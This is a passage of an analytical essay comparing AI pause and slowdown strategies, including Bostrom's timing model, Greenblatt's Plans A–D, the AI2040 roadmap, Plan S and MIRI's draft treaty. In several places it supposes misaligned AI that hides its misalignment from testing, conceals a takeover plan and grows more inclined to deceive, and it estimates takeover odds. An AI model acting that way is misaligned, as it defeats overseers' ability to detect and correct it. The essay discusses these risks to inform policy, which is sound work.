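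The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Full speed ahead!*. He accused Bostrom of choosing a framework that leads to reckless conclusions while leaving himself free to disown them as merely what the framework implies. He also thinks the model misdescribes what people want. He expects that, in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, an ordinary person would accept well under a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He offers no survey to support this, but the re-run above shows that preferences can be much less cautious than that and still change the result.

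Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but a surgeon asks the patient first. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched. Bostrom had told Kulveit that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision, patient or planner. That justifies doing the analysis but doesn't settle who gets to decide. On Bostrom's account, people's interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal wait.

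### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays, even for people now alive. Its yearly death risk of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The gap arises because the model spreads the risk of death evenly across people's remaining 40 years, while for most people the risk is low now and will rise as they age.

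Replacing the 2.5% with Carlsmith's 0.75% lengthens the wait in the example with 20% risk from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive would rise during those years. If the model also discounts the future and makes life after launch twice as good, the same change has a smaller effect, turning an immediate launch into a wait of about two and a half years.

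Medical progress could also reduce the harm of waiting. Suppose treatments that need no superintelligence cut the annual risk of death to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists. With AGI available now and a 50% starting risk of catastrophe from AI, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Waiting can be worthwhile even before the treatments exist, as long as people can see them coming. If the death rate doubled, perhaps because of engineered diseases or a war over AI, the best pauses would be shorter.

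One commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely such a medical breakthrough is, so its probability is in effect zero in his main results. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow and that almost nobody has chosen to be frozen after death for later revival, as some readers had proposed. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, and took this as another reason to pause as late as possible. The reply has some force, because a pause would lead to fewer deaths if it began after AI could do good medical research than if it began before. But it also means that a late pause may do less harm than his tables show.

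### Pauses that go badly

The model assumes that someone can choose the launch date. Near the end of the paper, Bostrom drops that assumption and lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Regulators might impose rules that add paperwork without reducing real risk. Development might move to less careful companies or countries. An exemption for national security could push AI into military programs with less oversight. If a campaign failed and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to the warnings. He also worries about overhang, and about a short pause becoming a permanent ban because each new group of decision-makers has its own reasons to delay.

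The dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use its own lead to pause, since this needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He thinks there is little scope for this at present, because any lead is a matter of months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might favor the military and stay in force after it was no longer needed. An international ban could avoid favoring the military if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centers were idle.

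A commenter objected that most of Bostrom's list describes failed pauses. If development continues elsewhere, for instance, nobody has achieved a pause. And a serious international pause would end when governments agreed that it was safe to go on, not on a preset date that lets companies stockpile chips and wait. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the list to argue that pausing is bad in itself. But campaigners can't guarantee a good pause, so they have to account for the chance of a bad one. Bostrom does not estimate any of these chances, so his list can't show that the dangers outweigh the benefits, or that late pauses are safer than early ones.

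### Whether extra years bring less or more

Throughout his model, each year of safety work in a given phase removes less risk than the year before it. That is an assumption too, and an example from an online forum shows what happens without it. Let the chance of success after x years of delay be

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance starts at 50%, rises 25 points to 75% in the first decade, and rises another 12.5 points to 87.5% in the second. This matches Bostrom's simple waiting model with a starting risk of 50% that falls by about 6.7% a year.

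Raising f(x) to the fourth power can represent four separate problems that must all be solved, each with probability f(x). The chance of success starts at 6%, reaches 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The first decade again adds 25 points, but the second adds 27, because progress on any one problem is worth more once the others are likely to be solved. The gains shrink only in the third decade, to 19 points.

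The gains over the first decade are about the same size on both curves, but with Bostrom's original mortality figures, the best wait is a little under 10 years on the first curve and about 26 on the second. Part of that difference comes from the second curve's much lower starting chance of success, and the rest from its gains fading slowly.

By the same reasoning, a late burst of progress can make early delay more valuable. Suppose alignment requires solving two problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved. One can be studied only with the finished AI system, and the other needs years of slow human thought. Early delay that raises the chance of solving the slow problem to 75% adds 12.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success. If a late burst also raises the chance of solving the other problem to 90%, the same early delay adds 22.5 points.

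## Plans that slow down at a chosen capability level

Bostrom's model includes a pause once AGI is ready, but it doesn't specify who would stop, what the AI could do by then, or how those who stopped would deal with rivals who kept going. A small group of researchers has worked out these details. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked the possible responses by how much political will each needs.

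| Plan | Who buys the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead over other countries | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by spending its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside the company does what it can | Almost none |

Greenblatt also described a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a serious effort and building political will is the most useful thing left to do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate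 of how much Plan A would help.

The 38-point difference between Plans D and A reflects more than the value of ten years of delay. A world that could agree on Plan A would also take safety more seriously, with more people working on it and more companies using precautions that already exist, and some of the benefit would come from that.

Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on making Plans C and D go better. The forum post objects that this treats political will as fixed when campaigners could change it. Its author runs a think tank that lobbies policymakers on AI risk, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Greenblatt's advice makes most sense for people inside AI companies, who can improve Plan C directly and have little influence over a treaty.

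### Plan C: a company spends its lead

A company following Plan C can delay for only a few months, so it has to choose carefully when to slow down. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote a roadmap for such a company, which they called a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* rearranges it and fills in some of the reasoning. The roadmap assumes a responsible company whose rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. Its leaders would accept a delay of several months but still lean towards going ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, and they expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

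The roadmap has four phases:

1. *Preparation* lasts until AI makes the company's research labour about three times as fast. Until then, Greenblatt and Larsen think, the models are too weak to pose a major existential risk directly and too weak to transform safety research.
2. *Mitigation and elicitation* begins at that point. The models are now capable enough that one secretly working against its developers could do serious harm, and also capable enough to speed up safety work a great deal. The company keeps building stronger models while it reduces these risks and learns to get good safety work out of them.
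3. In the *pause*, the company stops raising its models' general capabilities and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy and better at safety research.
4. The *post-handoff* phase starts when the company lets AI systems take over. They then develop their own successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

If Cotra's tenfold estimate for Anthropic is comparable to Greenblatt and Larsen's measure, the leading company has been in the second phase for some time, and the roadmap's next big decision is when to pause.

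Their default answer is to pause at "Min-H" (minimum handoff), the lowest level of general capability at which AI could take over both AI research and the continuing work of keeping AI safe. The company may still need to train the model specifically for safety research, as long as this doesn't make it more capable in general. Min-H only measures ability, so a model can reach it and still be untrustworthy, and the company would use the pause to make the model trustworthy.

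The distillation calls the roadmap's explanation for stopping at Min-H "pretty fuzzy" and reconstructs the argument. The reconstruction starts from the usual case for delaying as late as is safe. But beyond Min-H, the danger rises and the benefit of going further shrinks, because people would have to check the AIs' research before relying on it, and smarter AIs would spend more of their time waiting for people to catch up. Min-H is also the first level at which a handoff is possible, so a company that paused earlier would have to start scaling again before it could hand off.

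Suppose a company is eight months ahead of its rivals when it reaches Min-H. It might pause for six months and save the other two for after the handoff, when the AIs will also need time to build their successors carefully.

The argument assumes that reaching Min-H is fairly safe compared with what comes after it. The roadmap doesn't state this assumption. The distillation's author supplied it, and it may be the weakest part of the case. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to reach Min-H. If safety work needs hard conceptual thinking that people can't easily check, and AI is unusually bad at that, then a model good enough for the handoff might already be speeding up ordinary AI research enormously. The company would then have to stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when the models could change a great deal in the weeks it took to decide.

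#### What would move the pause earlier

A company with a large lead doesn't need to rush to Min-H. If it were 30 months ahead, it could stop for a year on the way and still have an 18-month lead when it reached Min-H. Greenblatt and Larsen think a lead that large is unlikely in Plan C.

Bad security is another reason to slow down early. If American companies can't keep their models and methods secret, and Chinese developers advance mostly by using what leaks, then an American slowdown leaves less to copy and slows China too. Early delay would then use up little of the American lead. In that case, the roadmap suggests that American companies might go at the speed China would reach by itself, a policy it calls "China match". They might never formally pause, or they might match China until Min-H and then use the lead they have kept to slow down further.

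This may be close to the real situation. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If so, a plan to save delay for the end would call for slowing down well before then. The American companies would first need some way to stop racing one another, because if only one slowed down, the others would pass it.

A company might also stop early because it doubts it can handle its models safely all the way to Min-H. Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some of that risk in exchange for more time at Min-H, where they expect the most important work to be done.

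#### What would move the pause later

The company should go further if more capable AI would speed up safety research even though people need to check the work. It should also go further if it had reliable ways of keeping stronger models from deceiving it and hadn't finished preparing for the handoff. It might also go further if it planned to end the dangerous period some other way, such as by copying human brains into computers so that people could work at the speed of AI. Greenblatt and Larsen guess that this might take three to five years with a huge amount of AI labour, and consider it almost hopeless in Plan C.

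Desperate situations are an exception. Under Plan D, the company will train stronger models whatever its safety team thinks. The team can't stop this, and the fewer resources people have, the later they should spend them. The team may therefore do better to save its limited effort until the models are strong enough to help with the most basic research.

A company could also stop scaling, let its rivals overtake it and give them whatever its safety research produced, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self-immolation". This would signal to governments that the company meant its warnings, but the rivals might not use the research properly. Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite unlikely that any company's leaders would agree to this, but find it plausible that in hindsight it will seem obviously right.

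They don't expect companies to choose a clear stopping point either. They guess that a company will pass Min-H without pausing, keep people nominally in charge for too long, and then lose track of what its AIs are doing because the AIs work too fast. The handoff would then happen without anyone deciding to make it. A threshold helps only if someone checks whether it has been reached and is prepared to act on the result.

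### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* applies similar reasoning to governments that have a decade available. The AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026 as a year-by-year story with long supplements. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Larsen. The team's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

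The timetable is roughly this:

| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal. They stop AI development for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models again, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts in essentially every profession. The governments stop raising the ceiling. |
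| Until 2040 | Enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment and on most other problems. |
| 2040 | People are confident enough in alignment to allow superintelligence. |

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The scenario delays it by ten years, with about five spent climbing slowly to the level of top experts and about five staying there. Kokotajlo describes the scenario as containing two literal pauses, one at the start and one at the top-expert level. A little of the delay comes early, some is spread over the middle, and about half comes at the end.

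The long pause comes at the top-expert level for much the same reason that Plan C would stop at Min-H. Kokotajlo expects such AI to be weak enough for people to control and strong enough to transform the economy and do most of the alignment research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that these models would be close enough to today's that the methods that mostly work now might still mostly work, whereas nobody would expect this with superintelligence.

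The long pause freezes only the quality of AI systems. Companies can still run more copies, and governments in the scenario limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. Kokotajlo thinks new designs are more dangerous than extra copies of a familiar one, because a new design can break safety methods that worked on the old one. More computing power would also make safer designs more practical. If a design that people could understand took ten times as much computing power as its rivals, a world with plenty of chips could still use it.

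Kokotajlo argues for taking years over this, rather than the few months available in Plan C, first because testing can't catch some failures. A model that knows it is misaligned may hide the fact until hiding no longer matters. He also expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to throw away a training run and start again, and these delays add up. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if people did all the work, but finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people.

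That hope depends on the first AIs being trustworthy. In the scenario, people spend the first years improving the training data, redesigning models to be easier to understand and testing the effects. This produces AIs that are honest in ordinary conditions, though nobody can prove they would stay honest in every situation. These AIs then look for a more reliable solution, and Astral Codex Ten describes them spending tens of billions of researcher-years on it. That effort would settle little if the first AIs were only pretending to cooperate, so the plan depends most on the work done before the AI workforce exists.

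A much longer delay has its own dangers. The agreement might collapse. The project also estimates that governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% might reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would gradually make it easier to train dangerous AI on modest hardware, and pandemics and nuclear war would remain possible. These are reasons to finish in a decade or two, but the plan allows the pause to continue past 2040 if alignment is still unsolved.

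The start date is a more urgent problem. In the scenario, programmers still haven't been fully automated by the end of 2028, and the deal comes in 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the plan's opening six-month pause would begin more than a year after AI research had been automated, leaving no gradual rise in capabilities to manage. Kokotajlo had already told 80,000 Hours that he wished the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He said that talks with China might take too long, and that a country that had already made sacrifices at home would be a more convincing partner.

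Kokotajlo does not expect the plan to happen. The team puts the chance of something like it at 5–20%, and he cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan happens.

### Keep scaling, or stop?

The AI Futures Project also considered Plan S, an international halt on the creation of new AI models. Eli Lifland, a co-author, thinks it would be much better than Plans B, C and D. His preferred version lasts at least three to five years, after which developers would scale up again, much more slowly than in Plan A. He prefers Plan A because he thinks an international deal has roughly a 35–40% chance of breaking down or being badly weakened within five years.

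Lifland argues that for any fixed amount of time bought, it is better to keep raising capabilities as long as people can be highly confident that this is safe. He gives two of the usual reasons for late delay, that better AIs help more with research and that they are more realistic systems to study. If the deal failed after three years of Plan A, the world would have three years of research by steadily better AIs. If it failed after three years of Plan S, the world would be better off than if it had never slowed down, but it would have much less research than under Plan A.

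Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's AI lets safety researchers work at twice normal speed. A three-year halt then yields six years' worth of research. If scaling raises the speed to four times normal in the second year and six times in the third, Plan A yields twelve years' worth. Suppose also that the chance of surviving the race that follows the collapse is 50% with six years' worth of research and 60% with twelve. Plan A is then better only if the chance of a fatal mistake while scaling is below about 17% over the three years, or about 6% a year.

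That 6% allows for regulators' errors, and the main objection to Plan A is that they would make many. One commenter on the two plans wrote that a halt needs only a simple rule against training anything new until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A needs regulators to judge repeatedly whether the next step is safe, while the companies keep their momentum. No one yet knows how to write rules that separate a good argument for a model's safety from a bad one. The commenter would first want a real halt of several years, so that everyone came to treat training a new AI as dangerous, and thinks Plan A's six months or so are too short for that.

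Another commenter, replying to the AI Futures Project, imagined how the judging might go. An Indian company publishes a harmless-looking paper on making its model more pleasant to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time it has begun talks with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, test results suggest the models have become more inclined to deceive. An overworked president must then persuade other leaders to give up a popular improvement because one score has gone up. The commenter thought such a system could slow progress in AI methods by a factor of two at most, and that the countries most willing to bend the rules would gain.

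Lifland concedes that a catastrophe from scaling too fast is more likely under Plan A than under a halt, and that a halt would be harder to get wrong. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous model by mistake, especially in its first years. By Lifland's reasoning, a halt would also have the smallest downside in those years, because the AIs would have had little time to improve. Even someone who accepted his argument might therefore want a longer stop at the start, while regulators learned the job.

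A different objection is that the extra research wouldn't be the kind people need. One critic in the same discussions argued that what AI does well now, or is on course to do well, isn't what limits alignment research. In the example above, if the extra six years' worth of research raised the chance of survival only from 50% to 52%, the chance of a fatal mistake would have to stay below 4% over the three years. The two objections therefore strengthen each other, because regulators have less margin for error when the AI's research is less useful.

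Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a harsher version of this criticism. In reactions collected by Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argued that people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thought the right answer was likely that nobody should push to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be tempted to reject it. He still thought Plan A might produce evidence that convinced leaders to switch to a halt.

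Lifland argues that stopping for longer might be less stable than slowing down. Better AI could help countries build the technology needed to maintain a deal, though he isn't confident of this, since progress might unsettle the deal in other ways. Kokotajlo adds that if a secret project exists, the open projects can speed up enough to stay ahead of it, which they can't do if they have stopped. The critic who doubts that AI will help with alignment thinks a total halt would be more stable, because it is an obvious line for countries to hold and moving closer to dangerous AI might weaken a deal.

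Some evidence comes from the project's own role-playing games. About ten began with the United States and China intending to make a deal like Plan A, and on average these went much better than roughly ninety that didn't. In about two games, however, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, the AIs couldn't do much alignment research, and after several years the world was hardly better prepared. Then a new administration ended the slowdown, and misaligned AI took over. This is the failure Lifland fears, but the players and referees decided how fast alignment would progress and whether the AIs were misaligned. The games therefore show that the scenario is coherent, but give little evidence of how likely it is.

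Lifland's comparison also assumes that both plans buy the same amount of time. If a halt's simpler rule makes it easier to negotiate or helps it last longer, it could buy more time than Plan A, and the extra years might outweigh the disadvantage of having weaker AI. He accepts that if the risk of a deal collapsing were very low, the two plans would be close and Plan S might be better. Similarly, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would see a strong argument for something much closer to Plan S if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades.

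## The case for pausing as soon as possible

Someone who agrees with Lifland that better AI does better research could still want to pause now, because a later pause might not happen. Katja Grace made that case in a short post in mid-2026, aimed at people who would support a pause at some point but not yet. Dickens added more arguments on 13 July. Neither specified what form the pause should take, which bothered some critics. "Pause now" could mean a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on new data centres, and a law that began as either might end up exempting the National Security Agency. One reader took Grace to be asking a simpler question, which was whether people have a good reason not to want today whatever pause they would want later.

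### Stopping takes time

Saving a pause until AI is near human level requires stopping at roughly the right moment, and Grace doubts that anyone can do that. Companies would keep building stronger models between the decision to halt and the start of the halt. According to one supporter, campaigners first have to persuade officials and the public, and somebody has to work out how to track chips. Governments then have to negotiate, probably more than once, and they might agree on a start date two years away. If AI keeps improving at twice its historical rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, each six months before the halt would bring as much progress as a year at the old rate.

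Several readers replied that a crude stop could come much faster. They said a frightened US government could order the few leading American companies to stop, then settle the details later, and they pointed to the controls it had just put on Anthropic's Fable model. One reader guessed that such an order would achieve about 80% of the effect. An agreement with China would take longer, though perhaps not long enough for Chinese companies to catch up.

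This is a good answer as far as American companies are concerned, but controls on releasing a model don't stop its maker from developing the next one, and they leave outsiders knowing less about both models. An emergency stop also depends on an emergency happening early enough. A system planning a takeover would hide its plan, so the warning would have to come from a weaker system.

Grace also doubts that anyone will know when it is time to pause. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and they are improving fast, so people who wait until they are confident will start very late. Stopping at the last safe model would require knowing that this model is safe and the next one isn't, and being able to contain the next one if the company builds it by mistake. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion in *An International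 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They would set the limits low because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

A contributor to the 2023 debate on pausing proposed getting round this with a conditional pause, which would start when tests show that models have reached a certain level of ability. Governments could agree on the trigger in advance and give up nothing until a model reached it. The trigger would have to be an ability developers can test for, such as running AI experiments unaided, because they can't easily test whether a model would turn on them. But METR already credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so by late 2026 a trigger like that, set with any safety margin, might start the pause almost at once.

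Stopping early also gives inspectors more time to catch cheats. If the world halts AI development when dangerous AI is four years of work away, they have about four years to find a secret project, compared with about three months if it halts when dangerous AI is three months away.

### What a first pause would change

Many people withhold support for a pause because they think it can't happen. Grace calls this belief a major obstacle and expects one successful pause to weaken it. The first pause would also leave behind inspectors, legal powers and officials with experience of running one. Grace would rather governments not attempt their first pause when everything depends on it.

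Readers offered Covid as a counterexample. Governments imposed drastic measures in 2020, and the political fights that followed may have left them less able to do so again. Practice seems to help only if people think the first attempt worked. Grace's defenders replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. They added that the US government also learned from Covid how to get new vaccines to the public quickly.

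The backlash might come from industry instead. One reader, evenly split on whether an early pause makes a later one more likely, imagined a pause that let China catch up and did so little about immediate risks that companies could fairly say so. An early pause might still be worthwhile even if it set this bad precedent. In the invented example used earlier, a twelve-month early delay yields 14.4 research-months and a four-month late one yields 20. If the late pause had a 50% chance of happening and the early pause eliminated that chance, the expected loss would be 10 research-months, less than the 14.4 gained. If late research ran at ten times normal speed, the expected loss would be 20 and the early pause would be a mistake.

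Another reader thought Grace had misidentified the obstacle. In this reader's view, most people don't support a pause because they don't believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that disbelief is weakening rapidly. There are signs of this. MIRI noted in 2026 that AI company CEOs and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, and that there had been a series of incidents involving rogue AI. If disbelief is the main obstacle, a pause becomes easier to get as time passes, and no rehearsal is needed.

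The same reader thought the best time for a pause was more than a year away, but urgently wanted plans for verifying one, because the means of verification help even before anyone uses them. The timing is the weak part of this reply, because more than a year from mid-2026 means the second half of 2027 or later, by which time AI companies may already have automated their research. For waiting to make sense, opinion would have to shift faster than the models improve.

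Grace's remaining argument is that people dislike AI but feel powerless because they believe nobody can stop technological progress. If they saw a government stop something, Grace thinks, they would demand more. A sceptical reader replied that people's preferences are mixed, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years. That is true, but people who drive every day also vote for speed limits. Using today's chatbot is weak evidence that someone wants a much stronger one next year, and the main proposals for a halt would leave today's models in use.

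### Why human level may be the hardest place to stop

Dickens thinks pausing soon would be hard, but pausing at human level would be harder. The first reason is that human-level AI would be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists would fight any attempt to stop them from exploiting it. Kokotajlo puts the value of automating the whole economy at about $40 trillion a year.

Dickens also raises the best counterargument, which is that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs. That might create enough political will to outweigh the money. Dickens hopes so, but doesn't think it is a reason to wait. But if AI companies automate their own researchers first, as Kokotajlo says they are doing, the dangerous stage could arrive before most of the layoffs. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work in 2036, but that is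 several years after the deal that slows AI down.

AI that is good enough to speed up safety research is also good enough to speed up capabilities research. Dickens expects it to help capabilities research more, because progress there is easy to measure and AI improves fastest on tasks with measurable results. During a pause, this would matter mainly if someone cheated. Work that used to need a team of PhDs might need only one person in a garage with the latest model, so inspectors would have many more possible sites to check.

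Someone working in a garage still needs chips, however. One defender of Plan A guessed that about 90% of progress in AI methods depends on large-scale computing, and Plan A relies on being able to find nearly all the chips. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this will stop working once an ordinary university's computers can train a dangerous AI, because countries that don't trust each other will no longer be able to check that an agreement is working. AI that does research cheaply would make that happen sooner. Garage research is therefore a serious problem for a ten-year pause, but a smaller one for a pause of a year or two.

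Dickens also doubts that a leading company would use up its lead by stopping when the time came. Continuing might kill everyone, but it might not. Stopping would certainly lose the company profits, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway. Dickens can't imagine executives weighing those options soberly under so much pressure to believe that continuing is safe. This is a strong objection to Plan C but a weaker argument for acting early, because a company that stopped today would also be certain to lose money, and the danger it avoided would seem further off. The objection mainly supports taking the decision away from the companies.

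Finally, cheap AI workers that anyone can copy would change society so much that Dickens distrusts any plan that begins after they arrive. One of Grace's readers noted that campaigning could also become harder if AI could fill the internet with persuasive articles against a pause. Plan A's supporters see the upheaval differently. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. But a plan written before a crisis, such as MIRI's draft treaty, can go out of date before anyone uses it.

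### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 as a full treaty text with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first, the two countries would be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

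The main limits cap the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit running nonstop at full speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
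| Above 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods | About a week |
| Above 10^23, on a model that already exists | Banned | About ten weeks |
| Above 10^24, on a new model | Banned | About two years |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, so nobody could legally train a new R1 under the treaty. The chip limit protects the highest threshold well, because few cheats would wait the two years needed to train one illegal model. It protects the other thresholds less well, because someone would need only about ten weeks to give an existing model more extra training than the treaty allows, in a building that inspectors had no right to enter. Scher and colleagues say that a discovery that made much better use of such extra training would be a major risk to the agreement.

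A limit on computing power also weakens as methods improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a model trained at the legal limit would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as many operations today. Some gains come all at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

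The draft therefore bans research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but they think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to break it, few enough for inspectors to interview and intelligence agencies to watch.

Most people's use of AI would continue. They could keep using existing models, and companies could still build systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars. Small training runs would need no permission.

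The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that can last a long time, even if leaders later choose a shorter halt. They suggest lifting the halt when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods work, and one closely monitored international project is ready to proceed. Governments could also use the time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

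During an early pause, people would do most of the alignment research, with help from today's models. Scher and colleagues reject the alternative of stopping briefly and having human-level AI do the research, because the first such AIs would have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable enough to produce useful research, and they think neither is likely. Some supporters of a long halt would also use it to make people more intelligent. One person who works on this thinks adults would be very hard to enhance, but that selecting or editing genes before birth will probably work within a couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up, so this is a reason for a halt of about forty years.

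The research ban is the draft's biggest drawback for anyone who thinks alignment researchers need better models. One critic, who has helped run war games of such agreements, considers the slowdown in practical safety research a major point against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments might misuse new powers to monitor computers and researchers. But they argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, since a handful of people might control the resulting AI.

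The draft is already becoming outdated. It lets existing models run freely because, in 2025, running them did not seem dangerous enough to forbid. Scher and colleagues warned that this would change once an AI could do catastrophic harm just by running, or could do much of AI research itself. A treaty would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would need much more intrusive inspections. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI is close to doing much of AI research, if it isn't already. This is good evidence for Grace's side, because every year of waiting makes the eventual pause stricter and harder to enforce. A government that adopted the 2025 text unchanged might also stop new training runs but let automated AI research continue.

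### Plan S

Under Plan S, the AI Futures Project's own version of a halt, governments would stop frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. Existing data centres and models would keep running, but nobody would train new models or look for better methods. The United States and China would put auditors in each other's projects and track every advanced chip. The AI Futures Project imagines computer scientists coming to see frontier AI research the way biologists see human cloning, and expects progress to slow at least tenfold.

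Plan S has a more modest purpose than MIRI's treaty. Lifland's three-to-five-year halt would end the race and give regulators time to learn before companies scaled up again. He would prefer a longer halt if he trusted the deal to last, with superintelligence perhaps 30 to 100 years away. The project doesn't recommend Plan S because, in Zvi's summary, a halt would be unstable and hard to win support for. The team also suspects that whatever followed the halt would look much like Plan A.

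Some readers wanted to make the halt more durable by destroying chips, chip factories and the machines that equip them. Scher and colleagues considered something similar. Rebuilding might take a country a decade or more, which would leave plenty of time to intervene, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using safe AI and governments will find the treaty easier to accept. Kokotajlo thinks destruction might be at least as good as Plan A, but isn't sure. He worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter a great deal in a world without data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them.

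### How far a halt is from Plan A

Supporters of a halt often hear that it is politically impossible and that Plan A is the realistic option. One supporter replied that nobody expects to get either all at once. Campaigners for both would start with whatever national rules and international talks they could get, the supporter argued, and by the time governments had done everything in Plan A, a halt would take only two or three more steps.

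For chips, a country that could verify either Plan A or MIRI's draft agreement could probably verify most of the other. Astral Codex Ten says Plan A needs joint control of the supply of new chips, shared knowledge of where the old ones are, and data centres that each side can audit. MIRI's draft needs all of these too. Plan A also opens with a short stop, and Scher and colleagues would phase in their treaty, beginning with transparency measures.

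The politics are less clear. AI companies would resist a halt more than a slowdown that let them keep growing. The critic who has run the war games guesses that a halt would be somewhat harder to achieve than Plan A, but isn't confident, because a halt would appeal to people who dislike technology, while Plan A would automate much of the economy. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to about how a halt should end. Critics complain that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan, and its defenders reply that the council could approve new training once developers had a convincing case for its safety. At that point, the same critic said, the world would be following something like Plan A.

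MIRI's treaty and Plan A differ most in how they treat research. The treaty would stop people from finding and spreading better ways to train AI. Plan A would make companies publish their training methods so that outsiders could check what they were doing, and would try to slow the search for better ones by other means. A government could start with a halt and move to Plan A later by ordering companies to publish. If it started with Plan A and then decided to halt, it could close the data centres, but every competent laboratory in the world would already have the published methods.

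## Building the means to pause before they are needed

Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a halt would start with many of the same steps, such as finding the chips and letting inspectors into data centres. Some people therefore treat when to pause and when to prepare as separate questions. They think the best time to pause may be late, but that governments have to start building the ability to do so long before then.

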